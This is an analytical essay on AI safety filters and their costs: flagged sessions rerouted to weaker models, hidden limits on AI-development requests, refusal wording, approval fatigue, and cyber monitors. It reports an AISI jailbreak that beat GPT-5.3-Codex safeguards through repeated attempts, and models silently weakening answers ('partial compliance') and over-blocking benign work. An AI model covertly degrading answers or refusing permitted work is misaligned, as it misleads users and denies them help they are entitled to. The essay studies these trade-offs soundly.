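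When a cybersecurity filter flags a Claude Code session on Fable or Opus 5.5, the session moves to Opus 4.8 and stays there until the user switches back, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026). Someone who misses the notice could work on the weaker model for hours. However, the flag does not carry over to a new session, whereas a banned user loses access altogether.

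An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and wrote that Codex has no rule against reverse engineering. If so, many of the blocks were false positives even under OpenAI's policy. VPNLab reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many accounts it affected, so the complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Refusals, visible fallbacks and hidden limits

Complaints are even less reliable evidence when users can't see the safeguard. Fable 5, for example, originally had hidden limits on AI-development requests. Anthropic apologized for them a day after the launch and said it would make them visible.

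| Safeguard | What the user notices | Main cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | There is no answer. | Time spent rewording the request or looking elsewhere |
| Visible fallback | A weaker model has answered. | A worse answer, which the user can check or replace |
| Hidden limit | Nothing, unless the answer is obviously poor. | A worse answer that the user may rely on |

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it hid the limits. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with "very few false positives".

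The argument is sound as far as it goes, because an attacker who gets a notice after every block can keep adjusting the request until the notice disappears. But it considers only the number of mistakes, and the total burden also depends on the cost of each:

Total burden = number of mistaken interventions × average cost of each

Suppose a visible safeguard makes ten times as many mistakes as a hidden one. If each visible mistake delays a researcher by two minutes and each hidden one leads to an hour of testing flawed code, the visible safeguard still wastes only a third as much time. A hidden safeguard could also lead a researcher to drop a good idea because the model's weakened version of it failed.

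A hidden limit like this is also harder to detect than silent rerouting. The Codex user in February found another model's name in a log. Fable 5 answered the affected requests itself, so checking the model name would not have exposed the limit.

The number of complaints depends on how many people notice a problem:

Complaints = users affected × share who notice × share of those who complain

If a visible fallback affects 1,000 users, 90% of them notice, and 5% of those who notice complain, the company gets 45 complaints. If a hidden limit affects 10,000 users and only 1% notice, the same complaint rate produces five. A product manager who went by complaints would fix the fallback first. Complaints can also overstate the harm from hidden limits, since people who know that such limits exist may blame them for any poor answer. When Anthropic made its limits visible, a rise in complaints could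 have meant more mistakes, more people noticing them, or both.

Making the restrictions visible did not resolve every objection. Some researchers complained mainly about the secrecy. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, described losing access for work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the policy itself, because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred no restriction on AI development at all. For those who object to the policy itself, a correctly flagged request is as much a burden as a wrongly flagged one, so a more accurate classifier would not help.

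### How people react to different refusals

The wording of a refusal also affects how users experience it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people in the US replies to questions that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. Each participant rated eight replies while imagining a given motive, for example collecting jokes for a book or looking for ones to offend people with. A reply could answer fully or take one of four restrictive forms:

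- A direct refusal declined without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal gave one.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- "Partial compliance" gave general information and left out the useful details, without mentioning that it had done so.

Participants liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections came in between. Earlier work summarized in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* similarly found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

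Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but it closely resembles the hidden limits that caused the protest against Anthropic. In both cases, the user gets a weaker answer without being told. The experiment couldn't measure how this harms users, because participants rated a prepared reply to an assigned question right after reading it and didn't need the answer for anything. A programmer who needs the answer might prefer a plain refusal to a vague reply that takes 20 minutes to recognize as useless.

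The ratings also barely depended on whether the imagined motive was innocent or harmful. The best predictor was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations, though people who liked a reply may have been more inclined to rate it as expected. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so a company can't use satisfaction ratings to decide when to refuse, only to help choose how. The evidence against a bare "I can't answer that" is fairly strong. None of the tested replies was a visible fallback, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer one to an explanation.

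### The burden of approving everything by hand

For coding agents, the alternative to a filter is often a person who approves each command. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, so they answer about 33 prompts for each one they reject. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were acceptable.

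In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who click through quickly also reach more prompts. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so developers working on their own systems might be more careful.

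Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the dangerous commands. Asking the testers to approve every command as well would have raised that to 943, adding almost no protection against obvious dangers.

Many people avoid the prompts by weakening the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Anthropic also reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly any command. If those are shares of all active users, the prompts give 48% of active users almost no protection against shell commands. If they are shares of the people with such rules, the figure is 24% of active users.

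The burden of prompts and the burden of mistaken blocks are equal when:

Minutes per mistaken block = minutes per prompt / share of reviewed actions wrongly blocked

If reading a prompt takes five seconds and auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of the actions it reviews, manual approval saves time only if a mistaken block wastes more than about 21 minutes. On the ambiguous operations tasks, where auto mode blocked 37% of authorized actions, that threshold falls to about 14 seconds. A filter therefore saves most users a good deal of time on routine work but may lose them more time than it saves when requests are vague. The comparison leaves out the hours an agent can spend waiting for approval while its user is asleep, and counting them would favor the filter.

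### The case for broad filters and the users' reply

Developers defend broad filters mainly by arguing that a missed attack does more harm than a mistaken block. OpenAI tuned its GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that they would sometimes stop low-risk work. At a precision of 24.1%, the monitor produces about three mistaken flags for each correct one. If every flag led to a block, blocking would be worthwhile on average when stopping a risky reply prevented more than about three times the harm caused by a mistaken block. That is plausible for a reply that helps someone break into a hospital, but much less so for one that explains a common scanning tool.

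The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user intends harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack a system that runs it. OpenAI also argues that serious attacks are campaigns with many steps, so judging each request separately would miss them.

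A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports tracking flagged attempts by account. After about ten hours of work, its testers had a jailbreak that got past the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards on 77.8% of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a single attempt would succeed only 0.75% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 7% of the time. A limit on flagged attempts per account could therefore stop many attackers who would eventually get past a filter that checks each request separately, unless they opened new accounts.

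The best unit for detecting attacks need not be the unit a company penalizes. A company can use an account's history to decide how closely to check each request and still block only the requests that fail the check. The extra checks on GPT-5.6 come close to this, whereas a mistaken ban blocks every request from the account.

Broad filters can also let a company release a model sooner. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company expected to block some benign requests at first but wanted to make Fable 5 available as soon as it safely could. If the alternative was no release, even a heavily filtered Fable 5 left most users better off. An early launch becomes a weaker defense of the filters' mistakes once the company has had months to refine them.

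Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose models without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the ones their employers approve. Some defenders are also turning to other models. Matt Brown, a penetration tester, told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules change without warning. He had already used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to find hidden commands in a gas monitor.

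The strength of this objection to filters depends on the gap in capability between the filtered model and the best unfiltered one. If the gap is small, the filter barely hinders attackers or defenders who can switch models, but if it is large, the filter withholds something valuable from both. The strongest objection therefore concerns defenders who can't switch because they lack suitable hardware or their employer forbids it.

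Identity checks are the developers' main remedy for these people. OpenAI says its Trusted Access program gives approved defenders wider access, but individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a hardware security key. A security company can meet these requirements more easily than a student or someone curious about a television. Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI could show how well the program works by publishing the share of approved users its filters mistakenly flag each month.
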